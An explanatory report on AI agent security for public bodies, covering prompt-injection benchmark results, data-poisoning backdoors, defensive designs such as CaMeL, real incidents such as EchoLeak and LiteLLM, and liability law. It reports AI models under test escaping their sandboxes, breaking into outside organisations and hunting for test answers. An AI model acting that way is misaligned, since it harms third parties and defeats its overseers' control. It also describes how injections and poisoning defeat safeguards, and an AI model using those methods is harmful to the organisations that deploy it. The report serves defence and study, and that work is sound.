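Sonnet 5 was the most robust model against both attackers, but Opus 5 dropped from second best against the older attacker to worst against the stronger one. Against the older one, Opus 5 had looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1, but without probes the stronger attacker broke it in nine out of ten attempts. Model rankings therefore depend on the strength of the attacker used in the test.

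The figures for Fable 5.1 include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic uses a classifier to detect dangerous requests about hacking, and Opus 4.8 answers the requests it flags. Customers who rent the model control neither the classifier nor the switch between models. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were on that model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. A safeguard against misuse by customers was therefore sending attacks to a model that was much easier to hijack. Gray Swan's benchmark showed no such effect, so it seems to depend on the attack. The effect may also be shrinking. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports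 that hacking-related blocks fell by about 60%.

Results also vary with the agent's task. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through the screen, 2 of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded. When it used a web browser, 29 of 1,100 succeeded, and none did once Anthropic turned on all its safeguards, which include a check on the agent's outgoing actions. That is a good result, but even if the 110 browser scenarios were a random sample of real situations, it would be compatible with an attacker who could still succeed in up to about 2.7% of those situations.

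An attack success rate of zero can also mean that the attacker was too weak. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) tried two published automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on frontier models, and neither found a successful attack, although human competitors had already been breaking frontier models for months. By contrast, *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by PromptArmor, a security vendor with an obvious interest in the subject, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

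### One per cent, a hundred times

Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time. If tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, 100 tries will all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 63%. It rises to 87% with 200 tries and to over 99% with 500. Under this assumption, an attacker who can send mail for free would almost certainly get in eventually.

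Measured success rates rise more slowly than that. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan's strongest attacks of 2025 succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. (The 63% matches the figure above by coincidence.) If the tries had been independent, each with a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, where 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first try and 78.6% by the 200th. Independent tries would have made success practically certain well before the 200th.

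The main reason is that targets differ. An average success rate of 1% can mean that attacks succeed 1% of the time in each of ten situations, or 10% of the time in one situation and never in the other nine. In the second case, 100 tries at a randomly chosen situation have only about a 10% chance of producing any success, because attacks never work in nine of the ten. The Shade results look much more like the second case. If every scenario had shared Fable 5.1's average of 9.26%, each would have had about a four-in-a-billion chance of surviving 200 tries, but nine of the 40 survived.

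Attack attempts also resemble one another. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden with RL-Hammer and PISmith, this time against a small open model that both could break. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282, but both tools had mostly reworded a few tricks. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked it in 40 situations they knew to be weak. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection gave way in up to 19 of them, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in up to 11. Testing a thousand variations of a trick that doesn't work is not much more useful than testing one, so a vendor who boasts of having tested against thousands of attacks may have tested against only a dozen distinct ones.

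Other factors raise the attacker's chances. People learn from failure, which is how human competitors beat every defence that Nasr and colleagues gave them. Attackers can also rent the same model or buy the same product and look for a text that works, without leaving a trace in the victim's logs. When Dziemian and colleagues sent successful attacks to the same model again, at least half of those against the Claude and GPT models worked a second time. After enough private practice, the first letter that reaches the water company therefore has a chance of success closer to 50% than to 1%.

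Attacks developed against one model can also work on others. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 in the competition worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, whereas attacks that had broken the weakest models hardly ever worked on the strongest. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. This transfer matters more than the 63% in a sector where many organisations use a few products from the same suppliers. Failures at a hundred hospitals would not be independent, because a text that works at one is likely to work at the others.

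### How many documents it takes to poison a model

Attackers can poison training data long before a victim uses the model. Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began normally, then contained a trigger phrase followed by nonsense.

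Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

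The planted behaviour was very narrow. The model wrote gibberish when the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 means noticeably worse text, and the poisoned models' scores rose by more than 200. They picked this behaviour because it can be measured during training. It would let an attacker disable a customer assistant by sending it the trigger, but it would not make the assistant hand over the customer database.

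Two smaller experiments planted behaviour more useful to an attacker. In one, a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights learned to switch from English to German after the trigger. In the other, the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which a developer adapts a model using a smaller set of example questions and answers, so that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. In both, the number of poisoned examples again determined the outcome. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. The study does not establish whether the same number would be enough for frontier models, which are far larger, or whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives commercial developers' later safety training.

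Still, anyone can publish 250 web pages. Getting them into the developer's collection is harder, and only the developer can check for that. The fine-tuning result is more relevant to a public body. If a supplier adapts a model to the water company's old correspondence, strangers have written half of the training material. But they have written only the questions, and the poisoned examples in the experiment also needed answers chosen by the attacker. Someone who can edit the company's replies, such as a contractor who cleans up the data, is better placed to poison the model than any customer.

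### What it costs to limit the system

If developers cannot rely on training or filters, they can instead build the system so that a hijacked model can do little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent on the principle that untrusted text it has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Each restricts what the agent can do.

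| Design | How it works | What untrusted text cannot do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Influence the agent through the results | A malicious user can still pick any action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data | Add a tool call or swap one for another | Change what goes into the planned calls, such as the body of a mail |
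| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Affect how the system treats other documents | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual model | One model has tools and never reads untrusted text; another reads it and has no tools | Reach the model that has the tools | Falsify the answer that the reading model returns |
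| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it on the untrusted data | Change the program | Alter the data that passes through it |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Steer the wording of the reply | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

The last column matters most to an operator. For the recruiter screening many CVs, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the map-reduce or the dual-model design. Either would stop one applicant from sabotaging the others, but applicants could still improve their own scores.

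CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the most developed version of the fifth design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works and tests it on recent models. Suppose a clerk at the water company asks CaMeL to summarise the latest letter about a burst pipe and send the summary to the repair crew.

1. A first model, the "privileged" one, reads the clerk's request and a description of the available tools, but no letters. It writes a short program: fetch the letter, have it summarised, mail the summary to the crew.
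2. A special interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the letter under a name, and the privileged model never sees the contents.
3. A second, "quarantined" model with no tools reads the letter and writes the summary. A hidden instruction can corrupt the summary, but this model has no mail account to misuse.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before every tool call it checks the operator's rules, for example that nothing from the customer database may go to an outside address.

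The guarantee is that only the clerk's request and other trusted information determine which tool calls are possible. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, a term from conventional software security. However, if the program contains a branch such as "if the leak is urgent, call the night crew", false information in a letter can still determine whether the crew is called. The summary may also be false. The check in step 4 is only as good as its rules, which the company or its vendor has to write because no model supplier can do it for them.

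CaMeL's cautious design means that agents complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks, with no attacker present. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, or about 24 tasks. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points, or about 15 tasks. Part of the difficulty is that an ordinary agent can read what a tool returns and adjust, whereas CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program before seeing any output. The researchers therefore had to add a description of each tool's output format first. The loss seems to shrink as models get better at programming, but whether a company will accept losing one task in seven or eight for security depends on the tasks.

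The same team ran 949 attack test cases per model. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. This comparison is weaker evidence for CaMeL than it appears, because a low score on these tests does not establish security. GPT-5.5 scored 0.0% without CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, since stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model tested. CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it, because its protection holds however cleverly the letter is worded, provided that the interpreter has no bugs.

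The remaining 0.2% of attacks exposed a gap, because all of them crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, three agents, each protected by CaMeL, worked together: one read a database of job applicants, one coordinated, and one sent messages. The user wanted a summary sent to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database passed harmlessly through the first two agents as data. The coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treats whatever the coordinator writes as its user's orders. The third agent wrote a program that also mailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

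Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data and the agents are flexible enough to pass on what they find. Their fix makes each agent send instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instructions. This reduced successful attacks to zero. Task completion fell by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

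This result complicates the question of who controls the risk. A town hall might buy a correspondence agent from one vendor and a records agent from another. Both vendors could truthfully show that their product meets the guarantee, and the combination would still leak. Only whoever connects the two agents can prevent that, and in a small public body this may be an outside contractor, or the job may not be assigned to anyone.

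### From the laboratory to a hospital or a power company

These rates alone don't give a hospital's chance of suffering a successful attack this year. The hospital would also need to know how many malicious texts reach its AI agent, how skilled the attackers are and what the agent is allowed to do. A hospital that receives ten such texts a week, or 520 a year, should expect one successful attack every two or three years at the 0.07% rate that Anthropic measured for Fable 5.1 on screen-based work. It should expect almost 300 a year at the 57% rate for the same model in the same month on the hardest programming test.

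Controlled experiments make attacks easier than they are in real life in some ways. Dziemian and colleagues let participants see the agent's whole conversation and told them exactly which action to aim for, and Shade trains on the scenarios it attacks. An outsider usually doesn't know which assistant a hospital uses or what its tools are called. In other ways, the experiments make attacks harder. Participants in the competition had a single exchange with the agent and controlled a single document, while a persistent attacker can send a series of letters or impersonate a known supplier. The tests also ran on the developers' own configurations or in simulated offices, whereas a hospital has its own tools, old software and exhausted staff.

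Some conclusions do carry over to deployed systems. The competition included agents with health-care tools, and people hijacked every model they attacked, so a hospital should plan for its assistant to be hijacked. It should not give the assistant both access to patient records and the ability to send external mail unless something other than the model decides what is sent. Comparisons within one test are also useful. Probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%, which is a worthwhile reduction, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, so permissions still need to be restricted.

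A power company can learn less from these experiments about its machinery than about its offices, because the researchers tested agents built on language models, not the small predictive models that monitor turbines and transformers. In the offices, an agent's access matters more than the attack's success rate. If the agent can only read mail and draft replies, an attack that works half the time is costly and embarrassing. If it can change settings on the grid, even a 0.07% success rate is far too high, since an operator would not accept a safety relay that a stranger could trip once in every 1,400 attempts.

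A useful test for either organisation would attack the system as staff use it, with its real tools and permissions, and count the situations in which an attacker who adapts could succeed at least once. Few hospitals could run such a test themselves, and a town hall could not. The results would also go out of date whenever the provider changed a hosted model or the rules for when an older model answers instead.

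## What incidents in real use show about control

Researchers who attack an AI system in an experiment know about the attack and can stop it at any time. In real use, one firm often knows about an attack while another has the power to act. Six cases from 2025 and 2026 show this. In four, the weak point was an AI product or ordinary software that an AI product or its developer depended on. In the other two, AI models broke into outside organisations while their developers were testing them, which shows how much control a developer has over a model on its own machines.

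### A hostile email in Microsoft 365 Copilot

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, the software searches the company's mail and files for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Those passages can include mail from strangers. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single specially written email could make Copilot leak confidential data from its input, without the employee clicking on anything. They named the flaw EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, and the researchers published their findings in June.

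EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection in a commercial product that already had defences against such attacks. Reddy and Gujral explain in their case study *EchoLeak* that the email carrying the attack had to evade a classifier that looks for injected instructions and then get around a safeguard that removes links. As in the experiments of Nasr and colleagues, an attack designed for specific defences got past them.

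Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so only Microsoft could repair it. Information Security Buzz reports that it did so without users having to install anything. This helps small organisations, because even a town hall that is slow to update its software got the fix. But Microsoft knew of the weakness, a serious one, for about four months before its customers did. The silence was defensible, because publishing earlier would have helped attackers. Even so, a hospital deciding that spring whether to let Copilot read its mail would have had to do so without knowing about the weakness.

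There are no known victims. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence of malicious use, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* quotes Microsoft's position that attackers did not reach sensitive user data. Microsoft is best placed to know this, but it also has an interest in reporting that no data was reached.

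### Stolen keys from the Drift chat agent

Drift, run by the software firm Salesloft, is an AI chatbot that many companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. To pass on a visitor's enquiry, Drift needs access to the company's customer database, which another firm, Salesforce, often hosts. So the company gives Drift an access token, a string of characters that opens the database to anyone who presents it.

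Between March and June 2025, attackers got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing program code. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens, according to Salesloft's own statement, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. From 8 to 18 August, the attackers exported large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce databases and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems, according to Google's warning about the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Larsen said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

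The internet services company Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed account of the theft of its data. The attacker entered its Salesforce database on 12 August and spent several days exploring it. On 17 August, they copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the copying job to hide the theft. Salesloft cut Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August, but Cloudflare learned only on 23 August that it was affected. It found 104 access tokens for its own services in the stolen text and replaced them all. It informed its customers on 2 September.

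Cloudflare could have disconnected Drift at any time, but it had no reason to check its logs until its suppliers warned it. Its staff then used those logs to reconstruct the theft. Salesloft could cancel the tokens, but did so three days after Cloudflare's data had been stolen. Cloudflare still wrote that it was responsible for its choice of tools and that "we own the consequences". Its customers had even less control, since they had chosen neither Salesloft nor Salesforce, yet the thief now had anything they had ever pasted into a support message.

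The attackers did not have to trick Drift's AI model, because they took access tokens from Drift's own cloud environment. SecurityWeek reports Salesloft's claim that a weakness in Drift was not the cause, but that claim is true only in a narrow sense. Designs such as CaMeL, which restrict what a model's output can trigger, would not have helped, because a thief with a token doesn't go through the model. Limits on the tokens themselves would have been more useful. Cloudflare recommends giving each connected application the minimum access it needs and accepting connections only from expected addresses. A water company whose assistant can look up customer accounts should ask its vendor where it stores the token for those accounts and how long the token stays valid.

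### A software package that many AI applications share

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use models from many developers through one interface. Because it sits between applications and models, it often runs on machines that hold access keys. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions collected passwords and cloud keys from the machines they ran on and sent them to the attackers.

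LiteLLM's maker believes the attack began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner it used on its own software. Attackers had already compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Some victims may not have known they were using LiteLLM, since other packages, including some for building AI agents, install it automatically.

The firm FutureSearch noticed the attack only because a mistake in the malicious code crashed the firm's system, according to the security company Integrity360. Within an hour, the attackers had flooded FutureSearch's public warning with automated messages and closed it using maintainer accounts they had hijacked, so for a while they controlled the place where LiteLLM's users would have looked for help. PyPI quarantined the two versions, and LiteLLM says its team then worked with the registry to delete them. Users had to replace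 every key on the affected machines themselves.

The number of victims is uncertain. The maker estimates that the packages were available for about 40 minutes. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, which reproduces a notice by the security firm Snyk, puts it at about three hours and gives a normal rate of 3.4 million downloads a day. If downloads were spread evenly over the day, there would have been about 94,000 in 40 minutes and 425,000 in three hours. These are not counts of victims, because one organisation can download a package thousands of times and many set their software to use an older version. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives a total of over 2,500 organisations, but an AI system wrote that summary and the OECD does not present it as its official view.

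The damage also spread beyond direct users. Tom's Hardware traces a chain from LiteLLM to Mercor, a contractor that handles data for AI developers, and then to unauthorised use of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted access. Anthropic had no way to inspect the software scanner at the start of that chain.

After the March attack, LiteLLM's maker rebuilt the automated pipeline that produces its releases. It also started signing its container images, which are ready-to-run bundles of the software, so that customers could check where they came from. On 21 October, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges, the new pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version. Customers who checked the signature would have correctly confirmed that the software came from LiteLLM, but they could not have learned from it that someone else was controlling the pipeline. Customers who used the official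 container image had been safe in March, but in October the attackers' version was also published as a container image, so someone who had switched to the official image because of the March attack could have installed it. Customers on the private enterprise release were not affected.

### Anthropic's business software

In early October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that it had entered the company's business systems as part of a programme that rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's staff tried for a few days without success, and that its AI agents then got in within 12 hours through flaws in software Anthropic had bought from other firms. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages, and the contact details and basic account records of some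 customers and partners. Anthropic says they did not reach its source code or model weights.

Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged part of the attack before Cathedral reported it, and that the company shut off access the same day. Anthropic could not repair the flaws, but Inc. Russia, citing The Washington Post, reports that it kept the affected services offline until their vendors confirmed the repairs. A company can take a sales tool offline more easily than a hospital can take its patient records offline.

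The two firms disagree about how serious the incident was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of hiding some of what it did. Cathedral, which sells security services to the US government, says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have handled its third-party software better.

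### When a model under test is the attacker

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, discovered an intruder in its systems through its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent system, which had reached some internal datasets and service credentials. Hugging Face closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not know whose AI had attacked it.

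Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not released. It had been testing them with the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full hacking ability. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in another vendor's software and used it to get out. They then broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI later added that the models had also used four accounts on other companies' services.

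OpenAI had most of the control before the attack, because it chose the models, the test and which safeguards to leave out. Once the attack was under way, Hugging Face did much of the work of stopping it, but it still depended on others. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because the requests contained real attack material. They instead used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that they could run on their own machines. Most public bodies don't have the machines or the staff to do this during a crisis.

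OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations in 6 of 141,006 test runs. The earliest cases were in April. A contractor, Irregular, ran the test environment. Because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, its machines were connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said otherwise. In the most serious case, the models obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a program that a model had published online ran on 15 real computers, including one belonging to a security company that the model had not targeted.

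The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins. They could have done something to prevent them, since the models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. But without Anthropic's logs they might never have learned of the break-ins, and Anthropic found them only because it went looking in late July.

No person was watching the runs closely enough to intervene, so whether an attack stopped depended on the model. According to Anthropic's account of the models' written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and continued, Mythos 5 considered the possibility and wrongly dismissed it, and a newer research model stopped once it had concluded that its target was real. Anthropic rightly warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. It also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to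 a failure of alignment, the training meant to make models act as intended. That explanation fits the facts about the internet connection, but it fits the behaviour of Opus 4.7 less well, and it reflects better on Anthropic's product. When Anthropic published its account, it was discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models.

### Who could see the failure and who could repair it

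| Incident | What failed, and who ran it | Who noticed | Who could repair it | Who bore the harm or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Copilot's handling of strangers' mail (Microsoft) | Aim Labs | Microsoft | Copilot customers; no known loss |
| Drift, 2025 | Protection of customers' access tokens (Salesloft) | Salesloft, after most of the theft | Salesloft and Salesforce; customers could disconnect Drift | Hundreds of companies and their customers |
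| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Publishing credentials (LiteLLM's maker), probably through a compromised scanner | FutureSearch, a user | PyPI and the maker; users had to replace their keys | Organisations that installed the package |
| Anthropic's business systems, October 2026 | Business software (outside vendors) | Cathedral, and in part Anthropic | The vendors; Anthropic could switch the software off | Anthropic, its staff, some customers and partners |
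| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Isolation of a test (OpenAI, using another vendor's software); dataset processing (Hugging Face) | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Each firm for its own part | Hugging Face; holders of four accounts elsewhere |
| Three organisations, April to July 2026 | Isolation of tests (Irregular, for Anthropic); basic security (the victims) | Anthropic, from its logs | Anthropic and Irregular; the victims for their own systems | The three organisations |

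In every case, at least one part that failed belonged to someone other than the party that was harmed or put at risk. Often that party could have limited the damage if it had known in time. Cloudflare could disconnect Drift, and LiteLLM's users could replace their keys. A small organisation may therefore benefit more from a prompt warning from its supplier than from a right to inspect the supplier's software, which it would seldom have the skills to use.

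Most of the parties in the table are technology companies with their own security staff, and Cloudflare sells security services. If Cloudflare missed a thief in its customer database for five days, a regional water company would probably miss one for longer. Sometimes the organisation best placed to help had no contract with the victims. PyPI, run by a non-profit foundation, quarantined the malicious versions of LiteLLM, and PyPI's automated checks removed the program that the Claude model had published.

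Only EchoLeak involved prompt injection, the subject of most of the experiments. The attackers of Drift and LiteLLM stole ordinary credentials, and Cathedral's agents used flaws in ordinary business software. Prompt injection may be underreported, because a misled model may leave only a slightly wrong summary that nobody questions, while a stolen database leaves logs and angry customers. Even so, these incidents suggest that an organisation buying an AI system should examine the accounts and software around the model at least as carefully as the model itself.

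### What the firms' own reports leave out

Almost everything known about these incidents comes from companies with a stake in how they are described. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Salesloft's first alert, on 20 August, asked customers to renew their connections but did not mention the stolen tokens. Weeks later, CyberScoop reported that the company had still not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account. Security firms, by contrast, have an incentive to play up what they find, since alarming discoveries are good advertising.

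Early reports, even careful ones, are also often wrong. On 26 August, Larsen and colleagues relayed Salesloft's indication that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Two days later they advised all Drift customers to treat every connected token as potentially compromised. A customer that had read only the first version could have left the thieves with a working token for its email. LiteLLM also admits that some of its updates during the October attack were inaccurate or incomplete.

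Hugging Face and OpenAI corrected their accounts too. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists changes to the duration of the attack, the description of the datasets and the role of third parties. By the end of July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, and OpenAI had published a seven-point update and promised more, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI says its own security team discovered the unusual activity, but its announcement gives no date for the discovery. The date matters for judging OpenAI's conduct, because on 16 July Hugging Face was still publicly wondering whose model had attacked it.

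The published cases are also an unrepresentative sample. OpenAI made its case public after Hugging Face noticed the attack, and that led Anthropic to search its own records. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, all four victims might still be unaware. Companies that keep few logs, or never search them, publish nothing and look safer than companies that search and report what they find. The six cases can therefore show how control was divided in particular attacks, but not how common such attacks are.

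### Europe and the question of outages

European organisations were probably among those affected, but the companies' reports rarely contain enough detail to identify them. Microsoft sells Copilot in Europe, so European customers were presumably exposed to the EchoLeak risk. The Drift theft hit hundreds of organisations around the world, but neither Google nor Cloudflare gives a breakdown by country. LiteLLM's maker gives no such breakdown either. Accounts of the Cathedral intrusion do not give the locations of the customers and partners in Anthropic's records.

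The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to identify the organisations its Claude models had attacked. Anthropic says it withheld the names to protect the organisations. The Record adds that Anthropic had not yet contacted one of them when it published. A European ministry therefore cannot tell from Anthropic's report whether a company in its country was a victim.

Attackers can also use European suppliers to reach others. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of a Python package from Mistral, the French AI developer, in a campaign that also targeted more than 170 other packages. LiteLLM was not affected because it did not use Mistral's package. A European public body that prefers a European model for its independence still needs to check the software that comes with it.

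None of the six incidents stopped an essential service. The attackers took data and credentials, and EchoLeak would have allowed the same kind of theft. This is to be expected while infrastructure companies use AI mostly in their offices. However, six cases are too few to rule out that an attack on an AI component has caused such an outage, and an operator might not recognise such an attack.

An outage at one of LiteLLM's business customers shows how difficult it can be to diagnose a failure, although no attacker was involved. Between 7 and 9 September 2026, the customer's AI gateway, which passes requests between applications and models, crashed dozens of times. LiteLLM traced the crashes to a one-line change it had made two weeks earlier. The change caused problems only when a model provider kept failing while a separate database was unreachable. To the customer, a deliberate attack could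 have looked much the same. Finding the cause required LiteLLM's knowledge of its own code. An operator that suspected an attack would need the same help from its supplier, as well as its own records of what had gone into the system before it failed.

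## What legal scholars say about who controls the risk

Suppose a letter to the water company contains a hidden instruction, and the AI assistant follows it by closing every open report of a burst pipe. No repair crew goes out, and the water ruins a visitor's car parked in the street. The visitor has no contract with the water company or its suppliers, so to get compensation from any of them, the visitor has to rely on tort law, the rules on harm that apply even between strangers.

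In tort law, a loss stays with the person who suffers it unless there is a good reason to make somebody else pay. Every EU state has its own tort rules, except on defective products and in a few special areas. Much of the European debate about AI liability goes back to *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report that the 16-member Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wrote for the European Commission.

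### Why the person in control should pay

The group gives four reasons for shifting a loss to someone: they caused the damage by behaving badly, benefited from the activity, controlled the risk, or could have avoided or insured against the damage more cheaply than anyone else. Bad behaviour is the basis of fault liability. Benefit and control are the usual basis of strict liability, under which someone pays even if they were careful. Many countries apply it to motor vehicles.

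Control matters partly because only the person who has it can prevent the harm. Suppose the assistant saves the water company €12,000 a year in wages and causes €30,000 of flood damage a year to strangers. Having a clerk confirm the closing of each report would cost the company €10,000 and prevent €25,000 of the damage. As long as the strangers bear the loss, the company saves money by doing nothing. The car's owner can do little except park elsewhere, and has no reason to do that.

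In this example, fault liability would be enough to make the company introduce the check if judges consider it part of reasonable care. The company would then owe nothing for the remaining €5,000 of damage, and would keep the assistant because it still gains €2,000 a year. Under strict liability it would also pay the €5,000, so it would lose €3,000 a year and give up the assistant. That is the better outcome because the assistant costs society as a whole more than it saves.

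Zech (2021), in *Liability for AI*, recommends strict liability for new risks partly for this reason. He also argues that judges who set a standard of care usually know less about a new technology than the firms that make and run it, and that strict liability gives those firms a reason to use what they know. The main objection to strict liability is that it could discourage innovation. Zech replies that it forbids nothing and rewards firms for making a technology safer. But it encourages safety only if the liable party can influence the risk.

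The owner of an ordinary car usually controls the risk, because the owner decides when, where and how to drive and looks after the car. The Expert Group points out that the owner of a self-driving car still chooses the destination and the time of the trip, but the producer's algorithms set the route and speed, and the producer takes care of maintenance. The group concludes that the producer may then be a much better party to hold liable.

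### Seven features that make liability harder

The group names seven features of digital technology that cause problems for liability law. Each is a gradual change, but the group considers them disruptive in combination. The last column of the table applies them to the ruined car.

| Feature | Meaning | In the water company's case |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Many components from different firms work together | The cause could lie in the model, the application or the permissions |
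| Opacity | People affected by the system cannot follow how it works | Nobody can read in the weights why the assistant closed the reports |
| Openness | The product keeps changing after the sale through updates and outside data | The developer may have changed the model the week before |
| Autonomy | The system acts with little or no human supervision | No clerk decided to close the reports |
| Limited predictability | The system responds to new situations in ways that nobody programmed | The vendor never tested this letter |
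| Data-drivenness | The system depends on outside information, which may be wrong or missing | Strangers write the reports |
| Vulnerability | The channels for updates and outside information give attackers a way in | The attack arrived by letter |

The group traces vulnerability to openness. A system that needs frequent updates and constant contact with the outside world must have built-in access for both, and attackers can use that access to make it malfunction or to change it so that it is more likely to cause harm. The definition also fits prompt injection well, although that was not yet a known problem in 2019. The water company opened the system to attack by connecting it to the mailbox, and the developer supplied a model that hidden instructions can steer, so both had some control over the risk.

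### Frontend and backend operators

The Expert Group found "owner" and "user" unhelpful and chose the word "operator" for the person who controls the risk of running a technology and benefits from it. A technology can have more than one operator. The frontend operator mainly decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it, as the private owner of a self-driving car does. The backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support. For a self-driving car, this is the firm that supplies its navigation service, updates its maps and software, and decides when it needs maintenance. A company that runs a fleet of self-driving taxis can be both.

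If there are two operators, the group would make the one with more control over the risks strictly liable. It rejected benefit as the test because benefit is often hard to measure. It expected the frontend operator to have more control very often, but less often as more decisions move to the firms behind the technology. To avoid uncertainty, it advised legislators to name the liable operator in advance. For highly automated cars, this could be the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national register.

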